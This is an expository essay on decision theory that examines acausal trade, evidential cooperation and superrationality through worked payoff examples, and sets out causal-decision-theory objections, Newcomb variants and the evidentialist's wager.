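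Leaving out a negligible term, the AI would maximise U₁ × (1 + γU₂). Here U₁ measures success at its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of distant AIs that make the cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose the builders have failed badly and the main goal is paperclips. With γ at 0.1, persuading 1% of distant AIs to make the cookie raises the total by 0.1%. An AI with 100 billion galaxies to turn into paperclips would give up as many as 100 million of them for this. Bostrom then supposes that the distant AIs capture only 1% of the surplus, that only 1% of them have human-friendly values, and that these values have only a 1% say in what those AIs do. That would still leave 100 galaxies for human purposes. (Bostrom's own figures are a billion galaxies and a thousand, ten times what his formula gives.)

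The builders would want a file that a superintelligence can easily guess and a civilisation like ours can't. Otherwise, a less advanced civilisation elsewhere might produce it by accident without being able to deliver anything in exchange. A superintelligence wouldn't have to guess exactly right, because it could make many different files. Bostrom estimates that it could easily make a septillion (10²⁴) if each took no more resources than a floppy disk, while making that many would ruin a human-level civilisation.

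This is one reason writers usually ascribe acausal trade to agents far more capable than humans, which can tolerate many wrong guesses. According to LessWrong, both sides also have to be capable. If one agent fails to see the point of trading and defects, a cleverer partner predicts this and defects too. The weaker side must also be able to do something that the stronger side values.

### Too many possible partners

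Modelling a partner takes resources. Mutual cooperation in the standard game gives each player only 1 unit of payoff more than mutual defection, so an agent should use less than 1 unit's worth of resources to find someone to cooperate with. If modelling each candidate takes 0.001 units and one in 10,000 is suitable, the search takes 10 units on average and isn't worth starting.

A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* thinks the situation is far worse, because there are more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, and those that care about apples in certain spots might make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of them or less. Perhaps half of those want the apples not to be there. Another commenter compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Many incompatible gods might reward belief, and the wager gives no reason to pick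 one. Likewise, if a partner who would reward an act is no more likely than one who would reward the opposite, the two cancel out.

Opposing goals cancel out only if the agent has no idea which goals are more common. Armstrong expects goals that are widely shared and simple to deduce to attract the most trade, so an agent could promote those goals instead of looking for a particular partner. This makes the search easier, but the agent knows less about whether any other agent's help depends on its own.

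Bostrom found that it is difficult to choose partners by their resemblance to oneself. If the builders want their AI to trade only with AIs that came from human-like species, they might define the cookie as the human genome. In a small universe, probably no other species shares that genome, so nobody can make the cookie. In a very large universe, some do, but vast numbers of other species have AIs that want their own species' genomes. A distant AI could then make almost any genome and expect to satisfy somebody, so the cookie would no longer single out AIs with a human-like origin.

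Large numbers of agents can cause problems even after the agents know what to offer. If too many distant AIs make the cookie, each one's share of influence shrinks until it is barely worth the resources needed to make the file. Bostrom suggests a *catchment area*, so that the AI counts only cookies from, for example, a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. If too many AIs are asking for cookies, somebody may make the right one anyway, and the AI can enjoy it without giving up any influence. To prevent this free-riding, Bostrom suggests counting a cookie only if its maker produced it specifically to trade with this AI. The AI would then have to judge what distant agents would have made if it had wanted something else, and Bostrom leaves open how to define that.

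### Norms in place of bargains

Critch accepts that separated civilisations may have something to offer each other, but he thinks the usual account of nested simulations is wrong about the important part. He argues that arguments and proofs about each other take less computation than simulations, and that a civilisation gains little by focusing on one partner. In his view, it should work out what all the civilisations reasoning this way would collectively value, and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once. It can also slightly influence what they value by refusing some kinds of trade, as a country does with an embargo. Critch considers agreement on such norms more important than any bargain between two civilisations.

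Critch's best candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, by which he means not entering someone's body, home or territory without consent. On the largest scale, these norms would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth, and civilisations that can't reach us to get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He thinks moral philosophy has always worked on roughly this problem, because it asks what beings who reflect on what they should do would agree to.

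Critch argues that such reflection can reach a conclusion in the same way as Payor's lemma, even though each civilisation supports a norm on condition that the others' reflection supports it. This answers the worry about circularity, but the lemma works equally well for any norm that the civilisations are disposed to adopt on these terms. The case for boundaries in particular therefore needs a separate argument. Critch offers examples and leaves the full argument for another time. He also doesn't claim that the norms are very powerful. People often break them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey them automatically.

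Bostrom reaches a similar position in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He thinks there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of the most powerful agents in the cosmos, and that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that conforms to them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines ways such norms could form, and calls modelling without contact the most speculative. Very different civilisations may use different decision theories or start from different assumptions, which would make their models of one another unreliable. A shared norm reduces the number of partners an agent has to study individually, but the agent still needs to know that they reason compatibly.

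### Whether a simulated world would serve trade

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, brought simulation back into the discussion in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. He argues that ours is the kind of world a trader would want to simulate, because it will soon be able to lock in deals. A simulation run for entertainment or social science would also show who holds power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Its owners could sell this information to neighbours who do want to trade, and those neighbours would then run fewer simulations of their own.

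One critic objects that the title is too confident. Every known decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can derive acausal trade from one and be very sure that it happens. Even if it does, whoever simulates us might follow a theory that doesn't recommend it, we might have nothing they want, or the downsides of trading might be too great. Davidson answers that he isn't very sure either, but that only some powerful agents need to follow a suitable theory. EDT and updateless theories seem to favour trade, and he thinks even CDT allows a version based on simulations. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation can hope that its actions will cause whoever is running the simulation to reward it. The critic isn't persuaded, and notes that decision theorists worked for half a century before anyone thought updatelessness worth investigating. That is a good reason to distrust any survey of the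 plausible theories, but it should reduce confidence that trade doesn't happen as much as confidence that it does.

The same critic objects that no civilisation can simulate all the others, so each has to study a sample and base its policy on the statistics. A civilisation could then take the benefits that others give on this basis and give nothing back, and if many did so, trade might collapse. Davidson replies that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each should expect a million others to simulate it. Each could then reward only the civilisations that it simulates and sees rewarding others in turn.

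This would deter free-riders, but it takes a lot of computation. To see how each simulated civilisation treats the million it simulates, a trader has to run those simulations too, which makes a trillion for the whole sample and more at the next level down. The traders would need shortcuts such as Critch's arguments, or a random stopping rule like the one in the ε-grounded program. Davidson himself asks whether we could reach this equilibrium.

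### Threats

An agent that can predict what another would do in return for help can also predict what it would do to avoid harm, which makes extortion possible. According to Armstrong, this kind of extortion works only against values that someone far away can make worse. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible loses nothing if a distant enemy makes none, but an agent that wants less suffering everywhere is more vulnerable, because the enemy could create suffering.

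A threat depends on prediction just as a trade does. Suppose a threatener gains 3 if the target gives in and loses 1 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. The threat is then worth making only if the chance of the target giving in is above 1/4. If the target always refuses and the threatener can predict this, the threatener has no reason to make the threat. But a poor predictor may still threaten such a target by mistake and then carry out the threat. A threatener might also commit itself before considering how others would respond, which starts a race to commit first.

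The best-known example is *Roko's basilisk*, an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. A newcomer to LessWrong who was worried by this idea asked about it in *Some doubts about non superintelligent AIs*. One answer was to imagine making things go well for oneself by using the same decision procedure one fears in others. A simpler reason not to worry is that people would already have helped or not by the time such an AI existed. Punishing them could benefit it only if their choices had depended on an accurate prediction of what it would do, and people can't predict an unbuilt superintelligence in that much detail. Critch has heard that thinking about acausal trade has harmed some people's mental health, and he blames dwelling on the worst possible trades.

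Davidson suggests that threats might lead most civilisations to avoid acausal trade, though he doubts that all of them would. A civilisation could protect itself by not modelling distant agents at all, since a threat it never considers can't change what it does. But it then couldn't make its help depend on theirs, and they would have no reason to help it.

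## The causal objection to both routes

Twins, participants in ECL and acausal traders all give something up to help other agents, though this help doesn't change what those agents do. Causal decision theorists think this is a mistake. In the standard game, the other player's choice depends on causes that a player can't affect when she chooses. Her own choice may be excellent evidence about the other player's, but they think she has no reason to cooperate, even if that evidence gives her reason to feel hopeful.

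### Why a causal theorist defects against her twin

Lewis would defect even against a perfect replica, reasoning that his partner would betray him or not regardless of what he did. Suppose the twin has already written down her choice in a sealed letter, and a friend who wants the player to do well has read it. Either way, the friend hopes the player will defect, getting 3 instead of 2 if the twin wrote "cooperate", or 1 instead of 0 if the twin wrote "defect". The player knows this without opening the letter, so if she cooperates, she acts against the wishes of someone who has her interests at heart and knows more than she does.

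An evidentialist can answer that the friend's knowledge screens off the dependence. An evidentialist who had read the letter would defect too, because her choice would no longer be evidence about its contents. But she hasn't read it, and she expects players like her who cooperate to have twins who cooperate.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defended CDT in a 1999 book, puts the objection in terms of making the best of one's situation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reports his view that CDT gets the most out of Newcomb's boxes given what they already contain, and that EDT doesn't.

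The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that the payoffs make defection rational by definition. In *Game Theory*, he treats a payoff as a record of what a player would choose. Ranking 3 above 2 for Alice means she would defect if she knew Bob was cooperating, and ranking 1 above 0 means she would defect if she knew he was defecting. She therefore doesn't need to know what he is doing to choose. Binmore calls attempts to show that cooperation is rational "magical reasoning", in which people twist logic to reach a conclusion they want. His favourite example is Kant's rule, under which both players would cooperate because that is best if everyone does it.

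The same criticism applies to the twin argument. Even if the twins will choose alike, neither can choose for both. Alice can only decide whether she cooperates or defects, and her decision doesn't affect what Bob does.

Binmore's definition covers only cases in which Alice knows Bob's choice. An evidentialist would also defect in those cases, so she fits the definition and can still cooperate with a twin whose choice she doesn't know. Binmore needs the dominance principle to conclude that Alice should defect when she is unsure of Bob's choice, and evidentialists reject that principle when an act is evidence about the agent's situation. The charge of magic applies to anyone who thinks her choice causes her twin to cooperate, but the twin argument doesn't require that belief.

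### Smoking lesions and tickles

Causalists also argue that acting on evidence leads to absurd results in medical cases. The smoking lesion is the standard *medical Newcomb problem*, a case in which a harmless act is a sign of a disease because both have the same cause. Someone in this case who gives up smoking to avoid evidence of the disease does nothing for her health and loses a pleasure.

The evidentialist's usual reply is the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in 1982. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably does so by giving them a desire to smoke, the "tickle". A person who notices that desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. The invented figures below, for 2,000 people, illustrate this.

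| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People who feel a craving | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| People who feel no craving | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Everyone | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |

In the whole population, smokers are almost six times as likely as non-smokers to have the lesion. But among people with a craving, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have it, as they are among people without one. A woman who knows whether she has a craving should therefore think her risk is the same whether or not she smokes, and EDT lets her smoke if she enjoys it. Ahmed concludes more generally that EDT depends on the agent's own conditional probabilities, which may differ greatly from population frequencies.

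The defence assumes that people know their own desires. If the lesion distorted the last step of someone's reasoning without her noticing, her choice would still be evidence about whether she has the lesion. Under EDT, she should then not smoke, and causalists would still call this absurd.

The defence also weakens some arguments for cooperation. Lewis thought that prisoner's dilemmas were "deplorably common in real life", which made Newcomb's problem hard to dismiss as a fantasy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that everyday examples set the two theories against each other. In one example, a job candidate's nervousness affects both how boldly she acts and how the interviewer sees her. If she resolves beforehand to be bold, her resolution may cause her to make a better impression. If she walks in shy and then acts boldly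 only because boldness would be a good sign, she knows why she is doing it, so her boldness is no longer evidence that the interview will go well.

The tickle defence is less effective for exact copies. A player may notice that she is inclined to cooperate and infer that her copy is too, but the copy also shares whatever step leads from the inclination to the act. Until that step occurs, her choice remains evidence about the copy's choice. Players who resemble each other more loosely may share little more than similar inclinations, and then the tickle defence can remove most of the dependence between their choices.

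### Why one-boxers end up richer

The best-known argument against CDT is that people who follow it do badly. One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, and one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also accepts that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million, but still calls taking both boxes the rational choice.

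On this view, a fair comparison holds the contents of the boxes constant, and two-boxers then always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average only because the boxes they face usually contain more money.

Lewis tried to find a version of this reply that one-boxers would have to accept. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. But if taking one box were irrational by those standards, the announcement would make taking it evidence of getting the million, and therefore rational. The same applies to taking both boxes. The announcement contradicts itself, so evidentialists can consistently deny that a predictor could openly reward irrationality in their sense. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument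 from riches doesn't resolve it.

Lewis's proof assumes that the player can't see the million. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT usually end up poorer than followers of FDT. Evidentialists who rely on the argument from riches therefore have to explain why it doesn't count against them too.

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of the 1,071 who gave an opinion on Newcomb's problem, 39% favored taking two boxes, 31% favored taking one, and 31% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results* (respondents could endorse more than one answer). Among the 48 decision theorists, two-boxers led by 73% to 21%. This suggests that the case for two boxes survives close study, although philosophers who find it convincing may also be more likely to enter the field.

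### Bets that drain money from causal reasoners

Lewis's reply depends on two-boxers never having had a chance at the million, so Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a causal theorist gives away money she could have kept. In their *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3. That makes the box worth 75 cents on average, less than its $1 price, so he keeps his dollar if he follows EDT.

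Under CDT, he should buy. The seller left at most one box empty, so the buyer's probabilities that the two boxes contain money add up to at least 1. At least one box must therefore have a probability of 1/2 or more, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to him. Once he has paid for it, he realises that it is probably empty.

A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit to refusing on Tuesday. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays 20 cents to cancel, even though refusing both offers would have cost him nothing.

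Causalists could reply that the buyer might make himself unpredictable, but the seller needs to predict his choice only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more and pays $1 for it, but the box he picks is worth about 95 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for the seller to profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer could toss a coin, but a seller who saw him toss it could empty both boxes.

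Another reply is that an agent may reasonably change her advice to herself over time. CDT recommends paying to be bound to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines the player, and taking both boxes afterwards, because she can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. A causalist could also follow whatever plan looked best before the first decision. This would prevent the certain loss on Monday, but the buyer would still lose money on average when the seller simply offers him the boxes.

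A more promising repair drops the assumption that the buyer has one exact probability for each box. He could consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. Since either box might then be the empty one, he would buy neither.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but this repair limits how much the offer supports acausal cooperation. The repaired theory still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it still defects against a twin, because defecting is better whatever the twin does. In the Adversarial Offer, no option is better whatever the seller has done, so someone can accept the criticism and keep the dominance principle.

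Ahmed devised a pair of bets that directly challenges that principle. Suppose the past determines everything an agent does, and let P be the statement that the past was such as to make her take bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Take bet 1** | Win 10 | Lose 1 |
| **Take bet 2** | Win 1 | Lose 10 |

Bet 1 is better whether or not P is true, and she can't change the past. But if she takes bet 1, P is false and she loses 1, while if she takes bet 2, P is true and she wins 1. The outcome that pays 10 can't happen, and neither can the one that pays 3 for defecting alone against an exact copy. Some causalists have amended their theory to avoid the loss, and Joyce has discussed whether this is a genuine decision problem at all. If it is one, it supports the twin argument more directly than the Adversarial Offer does.

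### Cooperation that a causal theorist can accept

The causal objection applies only when one agent's choice has no influence on the other's. DiGiovanni points out that agents who cooperate by reading each other's source code don't need an acausal decision theory, because each program's code causally affects what the other does. He accepts that a causal theorist will defect in a single game where the only options are to cooperate or defect. But he thinks many real dilemmas offer more options, especially between advanced AI systems that can make conditional commitments.

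Commitments between people are harder to read. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) rejects the idea that faces reliably reveal how someone is disposed to act, which game theorists call the *Transparent Disposition Fallacy*. He points to the countless cases of successful deceit reported in newspapers.

CDT can recommend paying a lot for a commitment that influences a prediction. A player who binds herself to take one box before Newcomb's predictor examines her raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do it. After the examination, the same commitment would only lose her the $1,000 in the transparent box. A player who is about to be copied has a similar reason to hypnotise herself into cooperating.

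A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay objects that causal theorists who keep making such commitments will end up acting like acausal theorists. DiGiovanni replies that the resemblance holds only where a commitment affects how others treat them. A causal theorist who expected a counterfactual mugging might commit to paying, but one who faced the request without having expected it would keep her $100.

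CDT can also recommend cooperating when a player doesn't know whether she is real. Lewis treated a replica as a predictor but didn't consider the choice from the replica's side. Suppose that the other player in the standard game runs one simulation of her and copies its choice. She can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and either way she cares only about what the original gets. If she is the original, defecting gains 1. If she is the simulation, cooperating causes the other player to cooperate, which gains the original 2. With s as the probability that she is the simulation, cooperating is better when

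2s > 1 − s

which means that s must be above 1/3. With one original and one simulation, s is 1/2, so she should cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, where the million is worth a thousand times as much as the sum she would give up, s need only be above about 0.1%.

This reason disappears if a simulated player would care only about herself. It also disappears if the other side predicts the player by proving something about her or judging her character, because neither method creates a simulated player that she might be.

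None of these causal reasons extends to ECL. A distant agent doesn't read the causal theorist's code, isn't descended from her and isn't simulating her. Their similarity predates any commitment she could make, so nothing she resolves now will affect it. She can accept that the universe is full of agents who think as she does and still see no reason to help them. Everett branches are a partial exception, because a resolution she makes now will shape every branch that later splits off from this one. But the people in those branches mostly share her values, so she has little to gain from cooperating with them.

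Much acausal trade has the same problem. If one civilisation infers another's existence from physics and general knowledge, nothing the second does influences the first's prediction. The second might suspect that it is inside a simulation the first is running, which would give it a causal reason to cooperate, but it lacks that reason if the first relies on arguments instead of simulations, as Critch recommends. The causal objection is therefore a serious problem for distant trade but doesn't apply to program games, although both belong to the simulation route.

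The theories also give different advice in everyday cases. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) considers projects that need many contributions, where a single contribution often makes no difference. It argues that EDT can require an altruist to contribute even when CDT doesn't.

### The evidentialist's wager

Someone who finds CDT more convincing may still be unsure of it. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that an altruist in this position should usually act as EDT recommends. The paper claims that someone unsure which theory is right should consider how much is at stake under each, and that the existence of similar agents elsewhere raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.

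In their example, an agent can take one or both of two boxes. The first holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second holds ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected her to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. According to CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the second. According to EDT, she can expect to save 9.9 lives by taking only the second box and 1.1 by taking both, a difference of 8.8. If she gives EDT a probability of 1% and CDT 99%, the weighted stakes are 0.088 lives for EDT and 0.99 for CDT, so she should take both. Suppose 1,025 other agents face the same choice, and each is one percentage point more likely to take only the second box if she does. The stake for EDT becomes 11.25 times as large, which makes the two weighted stakes equal. With any more such agents, she should take only the second box.

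The same reasoning can be applied to ECL with some invented numbers. Suppose that helping agents elsewhere costs an altruist 1 unit of what she values. If she helps, each of N agents becomes more likely to help by d, and each one that helps adds g units to what she values. CDT counts only her loss of 1, while EDT counts a net gain of Ndg − 1. If she gives EDT a probability of c and CDT the rest, helping is better when c(Ndg − 1) > 1 − c, which simplifies to

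cNdg > 1

With c at 5%, d at 0.01 and g at 0.1, she should help if there are more than 20,000 such agents. If there are a million, the gain according to EDT is 999 units, or about 50 when weighted by 5%, compared with a weighted loss of 0.95.

These figures leave out agents who share her values. If she correlates much more closely with them than with other agents, EDT may itself advise against helping, and the wager would then strengthen that advice. The wager works only for altruists, since a selfish agent has nothing at stake elsewhere.

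To show that people should weigh the stakes, MacAskill and colleagues compare two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, taking both boxes gains a stick of gum but, according to EDT, risks a million lives. In the second, taking only one box gives up a million lives according to CDT and gains a stick of gum according to EDT. It seems right to take one box in the first case and both in the second, but neither theory alone recommends both choices. The paper also reports a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes according to EDT were higher.

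The stakes are comparable only if both theories measure value on the same scale. MacAskill and colleagues think this is reasonable because the theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good each outcome is. Joyce, too, accepts EDT's account of value. The shared scale doesn't always favour EDT. In one of their cases, a player can secure $10,000 for charity by taking both boxes, or probably $20,000 by taking one. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and gives what he gets to a cause that cancels the good of her donations dollar for dollar. His choice always matches hers, so the stake for EDT falls from $9,600 to $4,800, while for CDT it stays at $10,000.

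Weighing theories in this way leads to a regress. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right may also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty, and one option is to follow the theory she finds most likely. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

The wager also looks fanatical, because enough agents can outweigh almost any degree of confidence in CDT. With the same d and g as before, someone who gave EDT a probability of one in a trillion should still help if there were more than 10¹⁵ correlated agents. Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future human lives. In an infinite universe, MacAskill and colleagues' argument works for any probability above zero. Everyone could then have to act on a theory that hardly anyone believed, merely because more is at stake according to that theory.

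That is a good reason for someone who is almost certain of CDT not to rely on the wager. It is a much weaker reason for someone who gives EDT a probability of 20%. That probability is hard to call unreasonable, since about a fifth of decision theorists would take one box. In the example above, she would need only 5,000 correlated agents, but she would still need a reason to think that d was as high as 0.01.

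A different response is to give EDT no weight at all. The forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* argues for this using *XOR Blackmail*, in which an honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for $1,000. The letter says he sent it because either her house has termites and she won't pay, or it has none and she will. Paying would prove that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends it, but paying does nothing to keep termites away. A commenter replies that if one wrong answer were enough to rule out a theory, none might be left. Ruling out EDT also wouldn't end the wager. MacAskill and colleagues note that it works equally well for FDT, which doesn't pay the blackmailer. Under FDT, though, the wager would count only agents whose choices come from the same decision procedure, and there could be far fewer of them.

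## Whether the two routes are one mechanism or two

When an evidential reasoner plays the standard game, all that matters about the other player is how much her own cooperation raises its probability of cooperating. That increase can be the same for a near copy and a skilled predictor, even if the near copy knows nothing about her and the predictor is nothing like her. Some writers conclude that cooperation between similar agents and trade by prediction are fundamentally the same, or that one is a special case of the other. Others think they look alike only because EDT counts evidence regardless of its source.

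### Three reasons in one sum

Suppose two civilisations see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. Each picks one person to play a single game. A player who cooperates takes on a 1% risk of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2% risk. Each player's risk is then 1% if both cooperate and 2% if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator's risk is 3% and the defector's is zero. Subtracting each player's percentage risk from 3 gives the payoffs of a standard prisoner's dilemma.

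These payoffs cover only a player's own survival, so any goodwill towards the other player has to be counted separately. The player then has three possible reasons to cooperate:

- **Kindness (K)** is how much she values the other player's survival compared with her own.
- **Direct dependence (d)** is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if she does, because the two of them decide alike. Until now d has meant the whole dependence, but here it means only this part.
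- **Dependence through prediction (r)** is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if she does, because her choice is evidence of what the other predicted and the other acts on its prediction.

Cooperating costs her 1. It gives the other player 2, which is worth 2K to her, and it raises her own chance of receiving 2 by d + r. She should therefore cooperate when 2K + 2d + 2r > 1, or

K + d + r > 1/2

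This slightly overstates the case for cooperating. The other player loses 1 by helping, and a kind player cares about that loss too, so K(d + r)/2 should be subtracted from the left-hand side. If K and d + r are both 0.25, the sum is exactly 1/2 before the correction, and the correction makes her favour defecting.

Direct dependence alone can make cooperating worth more than defecting. Suppose the other player is a near copy of her who has no information about her. She thinks it will cooperate with probability 80% if she does and 20% if she doesn't. Then d is 0.6, r is zero, and cooperating is worth 1.6 to her, compared with 1.4 for defecting.

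Prediction can, too. Suppose the other player is an alien whose mind has nothing in common with hers. It has studied her for years and cooperates only if it expects her to cooperate. If its prediction is right 85% of the time whichever act she chooses, r is 0.7 and d is zero. Cooperating is then worth 1.7 and defecting is worth 1.3.

The two cases respond differently to the same changes. If the alien had never studied her, r would be zero, but d doesn't depend on such study because the near copy never had any information about her. Replacing the alien with a differently built one that had the same knowledge and skill would leave r at 0.7, while replacing the near copy with a differently built mind would probably eliminate d.

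None of the three reasons has to be sufficient on its own. If K is 0.1, d is 0.15 and r is 0.3, they add up to 0.55, or about 0.53 after the correction, so she should cooperate.

Accurate prediction, which is common among friends, is not enough for a high r. Suppose Alice cooperates nine times in ten, and her friend knows this and always predicts that she will cooperate. The friend is right 90% of the time but would have made the same prediction if Alice were about to defect, so r is zero. The value of r depends on whether the prediction varies with the choice Alice is still making, given everything she already knows about how her friend sees her.

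### When the costs also fall on those who decide alike

In a very large universe, the effects of kindness and direct dependence can no longer simply be added together. Suppose 10,000 people play the wormhole game, each against a random stranger from the same population. One player has 100 close likenesses, whom she values as much as herself. If she cooperates, each of them is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate, and each of the other 9,900 players is one point more likely. She should expect 50 more cooperators among her likenesses and 99 more among the rest.

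Each of these 149 extra cooperators loses 1 and gives 2 to a random opponent, so together they lose 149 and give 298. Her own loss of 1 hardly matters by comparison. What she should do depends on how much she cares about the 9,900.

| Value she puts on each of the 9,900 | Losses, as she values them | Gains, as she values them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3 | Defect |
| 0.2 | 70 | 62 | Defect |
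| 0.3 | 80 | 91 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 149 | 298 | Cooperate |

The break-even value is about 0.24. If she cares only about agents like her, cooperating does more harm than good, because they bear a third of the losses and receive only 1% of the gains. If she cares about everyone equally, cooperating is worthwhile, because each act of cooperation produces gains twice as large as the losses.

In general, she should cooperate if her average concern for the players whose cooperation is linked to hers, weighted by the strength of each link, is less than twice her average concern for all the players. The overall strength of the links doesn't matter as long as the population is large enough for her own loss to stay negligible, because making every link ten times weaker would shrink the losses and gains equally. The million-agent model of Nguyen and colleagues has the same structure, with shared values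 in place of kindness.

K has to measure how far an agent's values extend to what another agent gains or loses, so "kindness" is a misleading name for it. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no sympathy for anyone, but if it wants paperclips in distant places too, it cares what happens to distant agents who make them.

A player can also have reason to cooperate with an opponent whom she neither resembles nor cares about. Oesterheld considers a prisoner's dilemma on Earth in which one player practises ECL and the other has never heard of it. If their values are equally common among cooperators elsewhere, the first player should give both sets of values equal weight. Her link with distant agents then has the same effect as a K of 1 towards her opponent. Like a player who cares about the pair's total, she does better by cooperating whatever her opponent does,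 though she can expect the opponent to defect. In a repeated game, she might still punish defection to some extent, because an opponent who could count on her cooperation would have no reason to stop defecting.

### A predictor who sees only a type

Prediction can be useful even when the predictor is poor. Suppose a player's opponent cooperates to the extent that it expects her to, but can tell only that she tends to overthink things. A thousand players fit this description, and each faces such an opponent. Her choice is weak evidence about the others' choices, so she expects ten more of the thousand to cooperate, counting herself, if she cooperates than if she doesn't.

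If the opponents have accurate beliefs about overthinkers in general, each will put the chance of cooperation one percentage point higher and so cooperate one percentage point more often. The thousand overthinkers will then receive ten more acts of cooperation, worth 20 in total, while the ten extra cooperators lose 10.

A selfish overthinker should still defect. She gives up 1 by cooperating, and her own chance of receiving help rises by only 0.01, which is worth 0.02. But an overthinker who cares equally about all thousand should cooperate, even if she doesn't care about the opponents. Direct dependence on her own opponent is zero in this case and r is only 0.01, so by the simple sum she should defect. If the opponents responded half as strongly to their expectations, the gains would fall to 10 and she would be indifferent.

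This case combines the two routes. Her opponent predicts her and acts on the prediction, as the simulation route requires, but it predicts the behaviour of a type of agent. Her own link to that type is statistical, as in the route that reasons about many similar agents.

The opponent's knowledge also affects who shares the losses from cooperating. Overthinking might lead people both to cooperate and to hold unusual values. If so, the players who decide as a given player does would tend to be the ones she cares about most. Among people who all overthink, overthinking no longer distinguishes them, and the losses fall more evenly on those she values more and less. This makes cooperation more attractive to someone with impartial values but does little for a selfish player, who still bears the whole loss from her own act.

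The weakest step is the assumption that the opponents' beliefs follow the facts. If the opponents have a fixed stereotype of overthinkers, ten more cooperators will not change it. Her choice would then have to be evidence about everyone whom the stereotype would fit equally well, including people who could not exist. The assumption is easier to accept for an updateless agent, who chooses as if she hadn't yet learned what shaped the opponents' beliefs.

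### Which is the special case

Oesterheld classifies superrationality as a special case of acausal trade. He says trade requires the agents to have models of each other, and each adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. He notes that this mirroring can be seen as creating a correlation between their decisions. Superrational agents already know enough to infer the correlation, so they don't need to model each other, which risks an infinite loop. This is why he recommends superrationality to humans, while most discussions of acausal trade concern superintelligent AI systems.

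Classifying acausal trade as a special case of superrationality is at least as natural as the reverse. If superrationality means cooperating because one's choice is evidence about another's, then a partner's accurate prediction is one of several things that can make the choice evidence. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes trade as a step beyond Drescher's approach, which gives some support both to the view that trade is the broader category and to the view that similarity and prediction are alternatives.

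Both classifications stretch one of the terms to cover any dependence between choices. If each term covers only its own source of dependence, neither includes the other, because the near copy gives a large d with no prediction and the alien gives a large r with no similarity.

Kovarik and colleagues also treat the two routes as different mechanisms. In their recursive simulations, an agent cooperates because the other side might observe what it does, though in an unusual way. Superrationality links the choices directly, without any observation. They add that superrational cooperation generally requires agents who would take one box in Newcomb's problem, while causal decision theorists can also use the simulation mechanism, as they can the reading of source code.

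That difference is important, but it doesn't separate the two routes. A trader whose partner predicts her from general knowledge alone may also have a high r, and a causal theorist would ignore r just as she ignores d. Being observed in a simulation is therefore only one form of dependence through prediction.

Program games lie close to the border between the two routes. Oesterheld told Filan that work on cooperating with copies is related to work on program equilibrium but partly independent of it. He knew of later papers on program equilibrium that cite superrationality, but didn't know whether the earliest ones were written with it in mind. Filan observed that a program that cooperates with its exact copy isn't maximising expected utility, because it just follows a rule written into it.

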